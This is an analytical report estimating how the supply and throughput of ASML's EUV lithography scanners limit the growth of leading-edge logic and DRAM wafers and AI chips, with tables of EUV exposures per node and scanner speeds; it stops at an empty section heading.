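# How far EUV scanner supply limits the growth of leading-edge wafers and AI chips

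## What does it mean for scanners to limit chip production?

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest circuit patterns on advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that do this, which are called EUV scanners. Each scanner can print only so many patterns a year, and every advanced chip needs a certain number of them, so the number of scanners in the world's chip factories sets an upper limit on how many advanced chips the factories can make. Analysts use that limit to estimate how fast the supply of chips for artificial intelligence (AI) can grow. The calculation is short, but it uses several trade terms that are easy to confuse.

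### Wafers, dies and nodes

Chipmakers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that suppliers slice from a cylindrical ingot and polish. The usual diameter is 300 mm, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). The factory, or fab, builds copies of the same circuit side by side on the wafer and then saws it apart. Each piece is a die, and a die in its protective package is what most people call a chip. Some wafers hold thousands of dies and others only a few dozen (Li, 2023). The fraction of dies that work is called the yield.

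Companies that design chips often don't make them. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, owns no fabs and buys its production from a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. The most important foundry for this report is Taiwan's TSMC.

Fabs measure their capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production in a month or a year. The research firm TechInsights uses this unit in *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025*, and the industry association SEMI (2024) also states world capacity in wafers per month. Finished chips can take up to six months from the wafer start, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, so a wafer started in October may not become a working processor until spring.

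A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller and more densely packed transistors than the one before. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm), but no dimension on the chip has matched the node name since 1997, according to EEJournal's *No More Nanometers*. One company's "10 nm" can be roughly equivalent to another's "7 nm". "Leading-edge" here means TSMC's 5 nm class and everything newer, and its rivals' competing nodes.

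### What a scanner does in one exposure

A modern chip is a stack of up to about a hundred patterned layers, each of which must line up with the one below to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. For each layer, the fab deposits a film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and prints a pattern into the resist with light. It then bakes and develops the resist, etches away the material left bare, sometimes implants ions to change the silicon's electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist.

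The scanner does only the printing. It works as a projector, sending light from a mask (also called a reticle), which holds the design at four times its final size, through optics that shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Each image covers only a small part of the wafer. According to ASML, a standard EUV scanner prints a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, which has room for one very large die or several small ones. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions while a narrow slit of light scans the pattern across the field. The machine then moves the wafer to the next field and scans again. After nearly a hundred fields, the wafer is full and a robot arm takes it away. Meanwhile, sensors have been measuring the position of the next wafer on a second table inside the machine. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* credits this two-table arrangement with a massive increase in production speed.

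An exposure, or pass, is one complete trip of one wafer through this process. Engineers also speak of exposing a single field, which ASML calls a "shot." ASML specifies the speed of one of its EUV models for wafers with 96 shots. In the arithmetic below, an exposure always means the whole wafer, including all 96 shots.

A single layer can require more than one exposure. When a pattern is too fine to print in one exposure, the fab can split it between two masks and send the wafer through the scanner twice, which is called double patterning. A hypothetical chip with 15 EUV layers, five of them double-patterned, would need 20 EUV exposures. Dividing the scanners' total exposure capacity by 15 instead of 20 would overstate the number of wafers they can handle by a third.

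Exposure time depends on what is being printed as well as on the scanner, as Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) explain in *ASML Dilemma*. The resist needs a minimum dose, or light energy per unit of area, and finer features generally need a higher dose. If the light source cannot deliver more power, the scanner has to move more slowly. ASML therefore rates throughput, in wafers per hour, at a particular dose, and a fab that prints at a higher dose may process fewer wafers per hour.

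### Why the finest layers need EUV

The smallest feature that a projection system can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the feature size. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, and ASML gives its physical minimum as 0.25.

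Before EUV, the best scanners used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm and reached a numerical aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between lens and wafer. At the minimum k1 that gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33, the same calculation gives about 10 nm. Real processes stay somewhat above the minimum, and the resolution that ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists for these machines is 13 nm. (A newer type, High-NA EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55 and prints finer still, at the price of a field half the size.)

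A fab can make an advanced chip without EUV by splitting a fine pattern over several DUV exposures, as the Chinese foundry SMIC has done at 7 nm. But DUV needs up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm where EUV needs nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and each extra step takes time and can introduce defects. Fabs therefore depend on EUV more for cost, speed and yield than because the alternative is physically impossible, though at the newest nodes those reasons are usually enough to decide the choice. Even on a 3 nm chip, DUV scanners still print most of the layers, and fabs reserve EUV for the few that need it.

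Chipmakers have only one supplier of scanners for those few layers. In its *Strategic report*, ASML calls itself "currently the world's only manufacturer" of EUV lithography systems. Tom's Hardware considers one rival approach credible, a Canon machine that stamps patterns instead of projecting them, but reports that no major foundry has committed to using it to make logic chips in volume.

### Logic wafers and memory wafers

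An AI accelerator, the kind of processor used in AI data centres, contains logic dies, which do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them in the same package. HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked in layers so that data can reach the logic dies fast enough. The logic dies and the memory are made on different wafers, usually by different companies.

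Leading-edge DRAM now needs EUV as well, so logic and memory makers draw on the same supply of scanners, and a calculation that counts only logic wafers understates the demand. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* links AI to ASML's sales growth in both markets, attributing the growth in logic to AI demand at the foundries and the growth in memory partly to HBM. Memory makers have some choice in how much EUV they use. Patel and colleagues pointed out that at the end of 2023 Micron was making the densest DRAM in the world with DUV alone. The number of EUV exposures per memory wafer therefore depends on the manufacturer and the generation, and may differ from the number for logic.

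### The formula

With these terms in hand, the whole calculation fits on one line:

annual AI output = scanners × exposures per scanner per year × AI share / exposures needed per unit of output

or, in symbols,

A = N × E × s / x

N is the number of EUV scanners in operation. E is the number of exposures each scanner makes in a year, allowing for stoppages and idle time. The AI share, s, is the fraction of all those exposures used for AI chips, and x is the number of exposures needed per unit of output.

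If 100 scanners each make 600,000 exposures a year, together they make 60 million. If every wafer needs 20 exposures, the scanners can serve 3 million wafers a year, or 250,000 wafer starts a month. If half the exposures go to AI chips, that is enough for 1.5 million AI wafers a year. These are round numbers for illustration, since real exposure counts vary by node and real throughput varies by machine and dose. Each scanner's 600,000 exposures average about 68 an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year. This realised throughput can be well below the rated throughput because no machine runs without interruption.

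The unit of output can be a wafer, a chip or a gigawatt, and only x, the number of exposures per unit, changes. For an accelerator, suppose that a logic wafer needs 20 exposures and yields 50 working processors, so each processor uses 0.4 exposures, and that the accelerator's memory takes up a tenth of a DRAM wafer with four exposures, which adds another 0.4. Then x is 0.8, and the 30 million exposures available for AI are enough for 37.5 million accelerators. Leaving out the memory would double the answer to 75 million with the same number of scanners.

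A gigawatt of AI chips means enough chips to fill one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, although authors differ on whether cooling and other overhead count towards the gigawatt. Here x, the number of exposures a gigawatt requires, is the sum across wafer types of the wafers needed times the exposures per wafer. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel uses this method in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He lists the logic and memory wafers needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia chips, converts them into exposures, and divides by a scanner's exposure capacity to find how many scanners a gigawatt occupies.

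The formula treats all scanners as alike, but a real fleet mixes old, slow machines with new, fast ones, so N × E should be a sum over scanner models. Also, s must be a share of exposures. Published figures often give a share of wafers, which equals the share of exposures only if AI wafers and other wafers need the same number of exposures. If AI accounts for 30% of wafers at 20 exposures each, and the other 70% need only 10 each, then AI takes 46% of the exposures.

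### Ceiling, growth and stock

The formula gives a tool-supply ceiling, the most that the available scanners could produce if nothing else were scarce. A forecast must also account for everything else that could run short, such as fab buildings, packaging, electricity, or customers willing to pay. The lowest of these limits determines actual output. In the strict sense, scanners limit chip production only when adding a scanner would increase output and adding more of anything else would not.

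The AI share, s, makes it especially easy to mistake a ceiling for a forecast. Patel calculates how many gigawatts a future fleet of scanners could support "assuming it's all allocated to AI, which it's not." Setting s to 1 in this way means that no scanner time goes to chips for new phones and laptops, so the result is a valid upper bound but a poor guide to the likely outcome. The ceiling also rises if fabs learn to print at a lower dose or with fewer passes, because the same scanners can then support more wafers. Any ceiling therefore holds only for the manufacturing process assumed in the calculation.

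The level of the ceiling is a separate matter from its growth. Suppose the estimate of 600,000 exposures per scanner is too high and the true figure is 450,000. The 100 scanners then serve 2.25 million wafers instead of 3 million, an error of a quarter. Now let the fleet grow by 20%. The ceiling also rises by 20%, whichever figure is right, because a constant error appears in both years and cancels. In general,

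growth factor of A = growth factor of N × growth factor of E × growth factor of s / growth factor of x

and only a quantity that changes over time has any effect. If newer nodes push the exposures per wafer from 20 to 22 in the year in which the fleet grows by 20%, wafer output rises by only 9%. The AI share can add to growth as well, but not for long. From a quarter it can double twice, which quadruples AI output without a single new scanner, and then nothing is left to reallocate.

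Finally, growth in N depends on the installed base, which is all the EUV scanners at chipmakers, whatever their age. Each year's deliveries add to it. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. This figure is only suggestive for EUV scanners, because it covers all of ASML's machines, most of which are older and simpler, and EUV scanners have been in high-volume production only since 2018. Still, a model that left out scanners delivered in earlier years would be badly wrong.

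The number of installed scanners determines how many chips the industry makes in a year, and those chips add to the stock already running in data centres. If ASML stopped delivering scanners, the 100 machines in the example would still process 3 million wafers a year. Yearly production would stop growing, but the stock of running chips would keep increasing. Ignoring chips that wear out, it would reach 3 million wafers' worth after one year, 6 million after two and 9 million after three. If ASML instead delivered 50 scanners at the start of the second year and 50 more at the start of the third, yearly production would rise from 3 million wafers to 4.5 million and then 6 million, and the stock would reach 13.5 million after three years. A ceiling in gigawatts is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies whether it covers the chips made in one year or all the chips in operation.

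## How many EUV exposures does a leading-edge wafer need?

A leading-edge logic wafer needs somewhere between 14 and nearly 30 EUV exposures, depending on the node, and a DRAM wafer needs about five. Nobody outside the foundries knows the exact numbers. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, for example, credits "EUV mask reduction" for part of the yield improvement at N6, a refined 7 nm node, but doesn't say how many masks TSMC removed. Most available counts are analysts' estimates or leaks to the trade press, with the main exception being a pair of industry averages from ASML.

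### Layers, masks and exposures

A process has as many EUV masks as EUV exposures per wafer, but fewer EUV layers if some layers are exposed twice (double-patterned). Most published figures are labelled "EUV layers", but many are counts of exposures. The best-known example is the drop from 25 "layers" on TSMC's first 3 nm process, N3B, to 19 on its successor, N3E. TSMC achieved this by printing some layers once instead of twice, which doesn't change the number of layers, so 25 and 19 only make sense as counts of exposures.

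The figure in *Terafab*, a blog post by fernandovd, who worked on EUV at ASML, is harder to interpret. *Terafab* assumes about 15 EUV layers for 4NP, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's B200 processor. It defines a layer as one pass through the scanner, but adds that some of the 15 are double-patterned and count as two. The wafer would then make more than 15 passes, yet the post's calculation uses 15.

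Whether a layer needs a second exposure depends mainly on its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. In *EUV Requirements Halved?*, Patel, Cozma and Ahmad (2023) put the practical limit for a single EUV exposure at a pitch of about 32 nm with the resists of the time. The limit is higher for vias, the vertical connections between metal layers. A second exposure lowers the 32 nm limit to 21–23 nm rather than halving it, because the second pattern never lines up perfectly with the first and the design has to leave room for the error.

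### TSMC's nodes up to N3B

TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, used EUV on up to four layers to avoid some DUV multi-patterning, according to van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. Van Gerven reports up to 14 EUV layers for N5. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) implies the same number, since it says N3B's 25 EUV layers are nearly 80% more than N5's.

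The 14 reported for N5 may be layers or exposures, but the difference is small. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives the node's tightest metal layer a pitch of 28 nm. That is just below the single-exposure limit, and Patel and colleagues count one EUV multi-patterning step on N5. The node would then need 14 exposures if the published figure already includes the extra one, and 15 if it doesn't. The extra exposure may also explain the figure of 15 for 4NP. However, TSMC's N4, a refinement of N5, uses fewer masks, so 4NP's true count could be slightly lower if it shares that reduction.

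The count jumped with N3B. Van Gerven reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told investors to expect more than 20 EUV layers at 3 nm. WikiChip Fuse later put the number at about 25, as did Patel and Ahmad. WikiChip Fuse suggests the process may originally have needed 26 or more, before TSMC introduced self-aligned contacts, which tolerate small misalignments and may have eliminated one double-patterned step.

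The figure of 25 for N3B appears in many other places, but few of them are independent, so five websites that agree probably draw on only two or three estimates. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* attributes it to China Renaissance, an investment bank, and to SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and Ahmad's article. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) cites AnandTech. A wiki page on the industry site SemiWiki gives a range of 25 to 28.

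### Why N3E needs fewer exposures than N3B

N3B was expensive and had poor yields, and many of TSMC's customers backed away from it. TSMC responded with N3E, which has slightly looser pitches. The company announced at the IEDM conference in December 2022 that single EUV patterning had replaced double patterning on three critical layers.

Taken literally, that reduces the count from 25 exposures to 22. WikiChip Fuse instead assumes that each of the three "layers" includes a set of metal lines and its vias, which saves six exposures and leaves 19. Patel and Ahmad also arrive at 19 and name six affected layers: the contacts, two via layers (V1 and V2) and the three lowest metal layers (M0, M1 and M2). This agreement is some evidence for 19, but WikiChip Fuse published several months later and may have known the earlier figure.

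The minimum metal pitch on N3E, at M0, is 23 nm, far below the 32 nm that a single exposure can handle. In their 2023 article, Patel and colleagues use N3E's M0 as an example of what double patterning can achieve, which contradicts the earlier list. A poster on the SemiWiki forum raises the same objection and concludes that N3E still has some double-patterned EUV layers. The research firm TechInsights seems to agree. Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* describes fewer double-patterned layers, and James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* describes a return to single patterning on some layers, which reduces density. A later AnandTech article claims that N3E avoids EUV double patterning completely, which is hard to reconcile with a 23 nm pitch. A range of 19 to 22 EUV exposures per wafer seems reasonable for N3E, with 19 the usual choice.

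The forum post also suggests that the replacement exposures use a high dose. If so, each takes longer than an ordinary exposure, and TSMC saved less scanner time than the drop from 25 to 19 implies.

### N2 and its rivals

The estimates for N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, are much weaker. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) gives 20 to 22 exposures and Caballo Compute's *TSMC N2 Node Economics* gives 25 to 30 or more, but neither names a source. In 2023, well before N2 went into production, WikiChip Fuse expected a much smaller increase in exposures than the one at N3B.

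In *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, ASML's Harchandani (2024) told investors that advanced logic would need an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025 and 25 to 30 in 2030. His slides define advanced logic as 7 nm and below, but an average over all such wafers could hardly reach 19 if N5 needs about 14 and the 7 nm processes need four or none. The 2025 figure therefore probably describes the newest nodes. If so, it is consistent with about 19 exposures for N3E and makes the low twenties plausible for N2.

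There appear to be no public estimates for TSMC's next nodes, A16 and A14, so the nearest guide is ASML's 2030 average of 25 to 30 exposures. ASML counts each High-NA exposure as two ordinary ones. Dassen (2024), in *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, expects four to six High-NA exposures per logic wafer by 2030. If those are actual passes, before doubling, ASML's average corresponds to roughly 21 to 24 passes through a scanner.

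Samsung's counts seem to rise faster. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet TheElec, reports 20 EUV mask layers at 3 nm, in the high twenties at 2 nm, and more than 30 at 1.4 nm. No public total exists for Intel's 18A process. KitGuru mentions versions of 18A with 17, 21 and 22 layers, but those are counts of all metal wiring layers, not EUV counts. For the later 14A process, fernandovd guesses an EUV count of 20 to 25.

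### Memory

DRAM makers label their recent generations 1a, 1b and 1c. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* reports that SK hynix used EUV on one layer at first, then on four for 1b and five or more for 1c, though the headline gives six. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) uses four layers for 1b and five for 1c. TrendForce reports that Samsung uses EUV on up to seven layers for 1c. These counts also apply to the DRAM in HBM stacks.

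Harchandani puts the average for DRAM wafers at five EUV exposures in 2025 and seven to ten in 2030. The average may not rise much beyond ten. Chen estimates that only about ten layers of a DRAM chip are too fine for a single DUV exposure, so to use more than ten EUV exposures, memory makers would have to print some layers twice.

A DRAM wafer needs five EUV exposures, a quarter as many as a 3 nm logic wafer, but there are many more DRAM wafers. ASML expected demand in 2025 to be 1.7 million wafer starts a month for DRAM and 0.7 million for logic at 7 nm and below. If every wafer needed ASML's average number of exposures for its type, DRAM would account for 38% of these exposures. This is only a rough guide, because some wafers in both groups use no EUV.

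| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | van Gerven; Tom's Hardware | High |
| TSMC N5 | 14 or 15 | van Gerven; WikiChip Fuse | Fairly high |
| TSMC 4NP | about 15 | fernandovd | Medium; one source, but close to N5 |
| TSMC N3B | about 25 | WikiChip Fuse; Patel and Ahmad | Medium |
| TSMC N3E | 19, possibly up to 22 | WikiChip Fuse; Patel and Ahmad | Medium |
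| TSMC N2 | 20–22, or 25–30 | Live in the Future; Caballo Compute | Low; neither names a source |
| TSMC A16, A14 | no public estimate | – | – |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | TrendForce | Medium; press leak |
| Samsung 2 nm | high twenties | TrendForce | Medium to low |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | over 30 | TrendForce | Low; a plan |
| Intel 18A | no public total | – | – |
| Intel 14A | 20–25 | fernandovd | Low; a guess |
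| SK hynix 1b DRAM | 4 | Chen; TweakTown | Fairly high |
| SK hynix 1c DRAM | 5 or 6 | Chen; TweakTown | Medium |
| Samsung 1c DRAM | up to 7 | TrendForce | Medium |
| Advanced logic, average | 19–21 (2025), 25–30 (2030) | Harchandani | Fairly high for 2025; 2030 is a forecast |
| DRAM, average | 5 (2025), 7–10 (2030) | Harchandani | Fairly high for 2025; 2030 is a forecast |

### What raises the count

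Tighter pitches do the most to raise the number of EUV exposures per wafer, because every layer that shrinks past the single-exposure limit needs one more pass. Storms (2025) notes that the critical pitches in both logic and DRAM are now moving beyond that limit for Low-NA scanners. Patel and colleagues count one EUV multi-patterning step on N5 and several at 3 nm, and thought in 2023 that a 2 nm-class process could have more than ten.

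Chipmakers also keep moving layers from DUV to EUV, especially in DRAM. ASML (2024) expects its customers to transfer more multi-patterned layers to single-exposure EUV through the rest of the decade. This adds an EUV exposure when the layer used to take several DUV passes, and saves one when it took two EUV exposures. ASML forecasts more exposures overall, so it evidently expects the additions to outweigh the savings.

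Backside power delivery may reduce the number of EUV exposures, even though it adds layers to pattern. It moves the power wiring, which is coarse, to the back of the wafer and leaves more room on the front for the fine layers. Intel (2026) claims that on 18A this cuts the number of masks by up to 44% at two of the lowest signal layers. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026), those metals can now have a pitch of 32 nm, which is just what a single exposure can print.

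Intel's 44% applies to only two layers of the chip, and Intel is advertising its own process. But the mechanism makes sense, and on this evidence backside power lowers the number of EUV exposures needed for a given density. TSMC's A16 also moves the power wiring to the back, so its exposure count could fall below the trend, unless TSMC uses the extra room to pack the front more tightly.

### Pattern shaping

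In early 2023 the equipment maker Applied Materials announced a machine called Centura Sculpta, which it said could replace some second exposures. The fab prints a pattern once, with wide gaps between the ends of the lines. Sculpta then directs an angled ribbon of plasma at the wafer to stretch the features in one direction only, until the gaps are as narrow as a second exposure would have made them. Patel and colleagues report a claimed selectivity of 20 to 1, meaning a feature grows 20 units in length for every unit in width.

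Applied Materials claimed that Sculpta could cut EUV use by as much as half on some layers. The company estimated that each time Sculpta replaced a second EUV exposure, it would save $250 million in capital cost per 100,000 wafer starts a month, plus $50 per wafer. Patel and colleagues thought Sculpta could cut annual EUV demand by $4.5 billion, or about 26 scanners at the $170 million per machine they cite.

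The "half" applies only to suitable layers. Sculpta can lengthen a line or enlarge a via, but it can't fit more lines into the same area, so it can't replace a second exposure that the fab needs for a tighter pitch. Patel and colleagues took the tool more seriously than many in the industry did, but they also warned that fabs couldn't use it everywhere. They expected fabs to use it first in the metal layers of a node due to enter volume production in late 2024 or 2025.

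It is unclear how widely fabs have adopted Sculpta since then. In November 2024, about twenty months after the launch, ASML still forecast a steep rise in exposures per wafer. ASML has a commercial interest in that forecast, but it also knows its customers' plans better than almost anyone. It seems safest to assume that pattern shaping may save a few exposures on some nodes, and not to count on it halving exposures when estimating any ceiling on wafer output.

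### The effect on wafer output

The 100 scanners in the earlier example make 60 million exposures a year. They can process 4 million wafers at 15 exposures per wafer, or 3 million at 20. A third more exposures per wafer therefore means 25% fewer wafers. The same scanners could process 2.4 million wafers on N3B but almost 3.2 million on N3E. By relaxing a handful of layers, TSMC gained as much N3 capacity as it would have by adding nearly a third more scanners, assuming the new exposures take no longer than the old ones.

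The uncertainty in the counts matters more for some nodes than for others. On N5 and 4NP, an error of one exposure changes the wafer ceiling by about 7%. On N3E, choosing 22 instead of 19 lowers it by 14%. For N2 the published figures run from 20 to 30, and the higher one gives a third fewer wafers. (A wafer on a newer node also carries more computing power, so fewer wafers need not mean less compute.)

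The rising exposure count also slows growth in the number of wafers that scanners can support. The midpoint of ASML's average for logic rises from 20 exposures in 2025 to 27.5 in 2030, or 6.6% a year. Scanner capacity, measured in Low-NA exposures, would have to grow that fast just to keep the number of leading-edge logic wafers constant. Using the ends of ASML's ranges, the required growth is between 3.5% a year (21 to 25 exposures) and almost 10% (19 to 30). Fabs that can't get enough scanners have a strong reason to reduce exposures, as happened at N3E, which makes growth near the top of that range less likely.

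## How many exposures does one scanner make in a year?

The average EUV scanner made roughly 350,000 exposures in 2025, or 40 for every hour of the year. That is about a quarter of what it would make running nonstop at its rated speed. Published ceilings are based on figures between 590,000 and 1.64 million exposures per scanner a year. Rated speeds are well documented, but actual throughput has to be inferred from one set of ASML slides and estimates of how many wafers the industry made.

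### Rated throughput by model

ASML rates its scanners for a wafer with 96 full fields and a dose of 30 mJ/cm². The ratings below for the 3400B, 3400C and 3600D come from *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides. Those for later models come from the roadmap that Tom's Hardware published.

| Model | Rated wafers per hour | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 112 | to about 2019 |
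| NXE:3400C | 135 | from 2019 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | from about 2021 |
| NXE:3800E | 195 at launch, later 220 to 230 | from 2024 |
| NXE:3800F | at least 260 | 2027–2028 |
| NXE:4200G | at least 300 | 2030–2031 |
| NXE:4200H | at least 330 | 2032–2033 |
| NXE:4600 | at least 400 | about 2031 or later |

New models don't always launch at their planned speed. In mid-2023 ASML planned to introduce the 3800E at the end of that year at 220 wafers per hour or more, but the first machines shipped in March 2024 at 195. A speed of 220 became normal only in 2025. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes many field upgrades to 220 in the first half of that year and says that new machines were by then leaving the factory at full specification. A further upgrade package adds 10 wafers per hour, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

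ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes the higher speed to faster wafer stages (the tables that carry the wafers), a new wafer handler and a more powerful light source. Storms puts the improvement over the 3600D at 38%. Chipmakers can add capacity with faster machines instead of more machines. In its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), ASML expected advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024, with about the same number of new systems.

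### What sets the speed

At 220 wafers per hour, a scanner has 16.4 seconds for each wafer, or 0.17 seconds to scan each of the 96 fields and step to the next.

The scan slows in proportion as the dose rises or the source power falls, but it can't go faster than the stages' top speed. With a strong source and a low dose, the stages set the limit, and more light doesn't make the scan faster. Patel and colleagues argue that this is why double patterning takes less scanner time than it seems to. Each of the two exposures prints coarser features, which need a much lower dose, so the scanner can run as fast as its stages permit.

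Chip layout also matters, because a design that fills only two thirds of the maximum field needs about 50% more fields to cover the wafer, and the stages have to stop, step and accelerate for each one.

Older ratings suggest how much a higher dose slows a scanner. AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* puts the 3400C at more than 170 wafers per hour, while the 2023 slides give 135 for the same model, probably because ASML used to quote throughput at 20 mJ/cm² and later switched to 30. If both ratings describe the same configuration, the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds per wafer, raising the total from 21.2 to 26.7 seconds, of which about 10 don't depend on the dose. On those assumptions, a 3400C would process about 95 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm² and 83 at 60. Newer models also slow down at higher doses, but should do so less because their sources are stronger.

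Fabs keep their doses secret. Patel and colleagues say that the dose needed rises exponentially as features shrink, and that source power has not kept up. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's High-NA EXE:5200B is rated at 175 wafers per hour at a dose of 50 mJ/cm². The use of that dose for the rating suggests that 30 mJ/cm² is low for the finest patterns.

The 220 wafers per hour that ASML's slides give for the 3800E also assumes a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source. Tin from the source gradually dirties this mirror, which slows the scanner until someone cleans or replaces the mirror. Many fabs also cover the mask with a pellicle, a very thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern. The current pellicle transmits just over 90% of the light, according to Tom's Hardware. EUV masks are mirrors, so the light passes through the pellicle twice, and at 90% per pass,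 81% gets through. A carbon nanotube pellicle with 97% transmission would let through 94%.

### The 1,000 W source

ASML makes EUV light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. Its most powerful industrial source delivers 600 W. In February 2026 the company demonstrated 1,000 W. ASML's Michael Purvis says the new source can sustain this power under customers' requirements, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026).

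According to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026), the new source fires at 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000 and shapes them better before turning them into plasma. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, a second thins it out, and a third produces the plasma that emits the light. ASML expects about 330 wafers per hour from this source. Throughput would be 50% higher with two thirds more light, as expected if the scanner spends part of the time per wafer moving its stages.

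ASML needs more than a more powerful light source to reach 330 wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* lists a new debris collector, optics that transmit more light, faster stages for both mask and wafer, and new resists and pellicles, some of which other companies have to develop. At the time of the demonstration, no shipping machine used the three-pulse method, and the faster droplet generator was still years from commercial use. Patel and colleagues had warned in 2023 that more than 600 W might wear out mirrors and masks unacceptably fast, and a demonstration of the source alone can't show whether it would.

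The dates given for reaching 330 wafers per hour also differ. Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's Low-NA EUV business, told Reuters that customers could reach it by 2030, but the roadmap in the table puts it in 2032–2033. The difference hardly matters for a forecast that ends in 2030, because even on the earlier date very few such machines would be running by then, but it matters a lot for later years. Van Gerven reports an eventual target of 400 to 500 wafers per hour.

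### Two assumptions and an old rule

The two most detailed public calculations start from very different speeds. fernandovd takes the 3800E's rating and assumes that the machine is up 85% of the time:

220 × 24 × 365 × 0.85 = 1.64 million exposures a year

Patel assumes 75 wafers per hour and 90% uptime:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.90 = 0.59 million exposures a year

The first result is 2.8 times the second, entirely because the hourly speeds differ. Both uptimes are reasonable. fernandovd's 85% allows for maintenance, mask changes, light source service, calibration and breakdowns. ASML is aiming for 90% and later 93% on its High-NA machines, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. But uptime measures how much of the time a scanner is able to work, which includes time when it has no wafers to print and makes no exposures.

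Patel doesn't explain the figure of 75 wafers an hour. It makes more sense as a rough average for the machines in use, including older models and time spent waiting. It can hardly be the running speed of a new scanner at a high dose. Even if all of a 3800E's time per wafer grew in proportion to the dose, the fab would have to print at 88 mJ/cm² to slow the machine from 220 wafers an hour to 75. Patel also says he ignores improvements in throughput for simplicity, so his figure becomes more pessimistic the further ahead one applies it.

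AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* gives a third figure, a planning rule it attributes to ASML of one scanner per EUV layer for roughly every 45,000 wafer starts a month. That is about 540,000 exposures a year, or 62 an hour. Live in the Future dates the rule to 2018. The scanner on sale then, the 3400B, was rated at 112 wafers per hour at today's standard dose, so following the rule meant planning for 55% of the rated speed.

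Live in the Future updates the rule to between 55,000 and 60,000 wafer starts a month, on the grounds that a modern scanner is 44% faster than "earlier models". The 44% comes from comparing 230 wafers per hour with the 3600D's 160, but the 3600D did not yet exist in 2018. Today's best machine is about twice as fast as the 3400B. With the 3400B as the baseline, the same rule would give about 90,000 wafer starts a month, or 1.1 million exposures a year.

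### ASML's own count

The 2023 slides give a running total of the wafers that customers had exposed on EUV scanners. It was 4 million at the end of 2018 and 111 million at the end of 2022. The total must count exposures rather than separate wafers, because the 52 million added in 2022 alone would otherwise have been more than 40% of the world's 300 mm wafers that year. The slides also give the number of scanners shipped, so we can calculate the average number of exposures per scanner.

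| Year | Exposures (millions) | Scanners shipped, average over the year | Exposures per scanner | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 40 | 150,000 | 17 |
| 2020 | 16 | 69 | 230,000 | 26 |
| 2021 | 33 | 106 | 310,000 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 | 154 | 340,000 | 39 |

The early totals may be less reliable. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports an ASML metric that comes to only about 2 million wafers by the end of 2018, half the number on the slides. A discrepancy of that size no longer matters by 2022.

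In 2022, the average scanner made far fewer exposures than even Patel assumes, but that average includes machines that had only just left ASML's factory. Of the 127 scanners that customers had received by the start of the year, 51 made more than half a million exposures each. So about 40% of the machines that could have worked a full year came close to the old planning rule or exceeded it.

The slides also include records for single machines. A 3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day in February 2022, and a record set in June averaged more than 2,900 a day over a week. The weekly record works out at 121 wafers per hour, or 76% of the 3600D's rated speed. At that rate, a scanner would make just over a million exposures in a year. fernandovd assumes that every machine runs at 85% of its rated speed every week, which is higher than the weekly record. Fabs may have improved since, but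 85% is a poor estimate of an average.

### A check against wafer output in 2025

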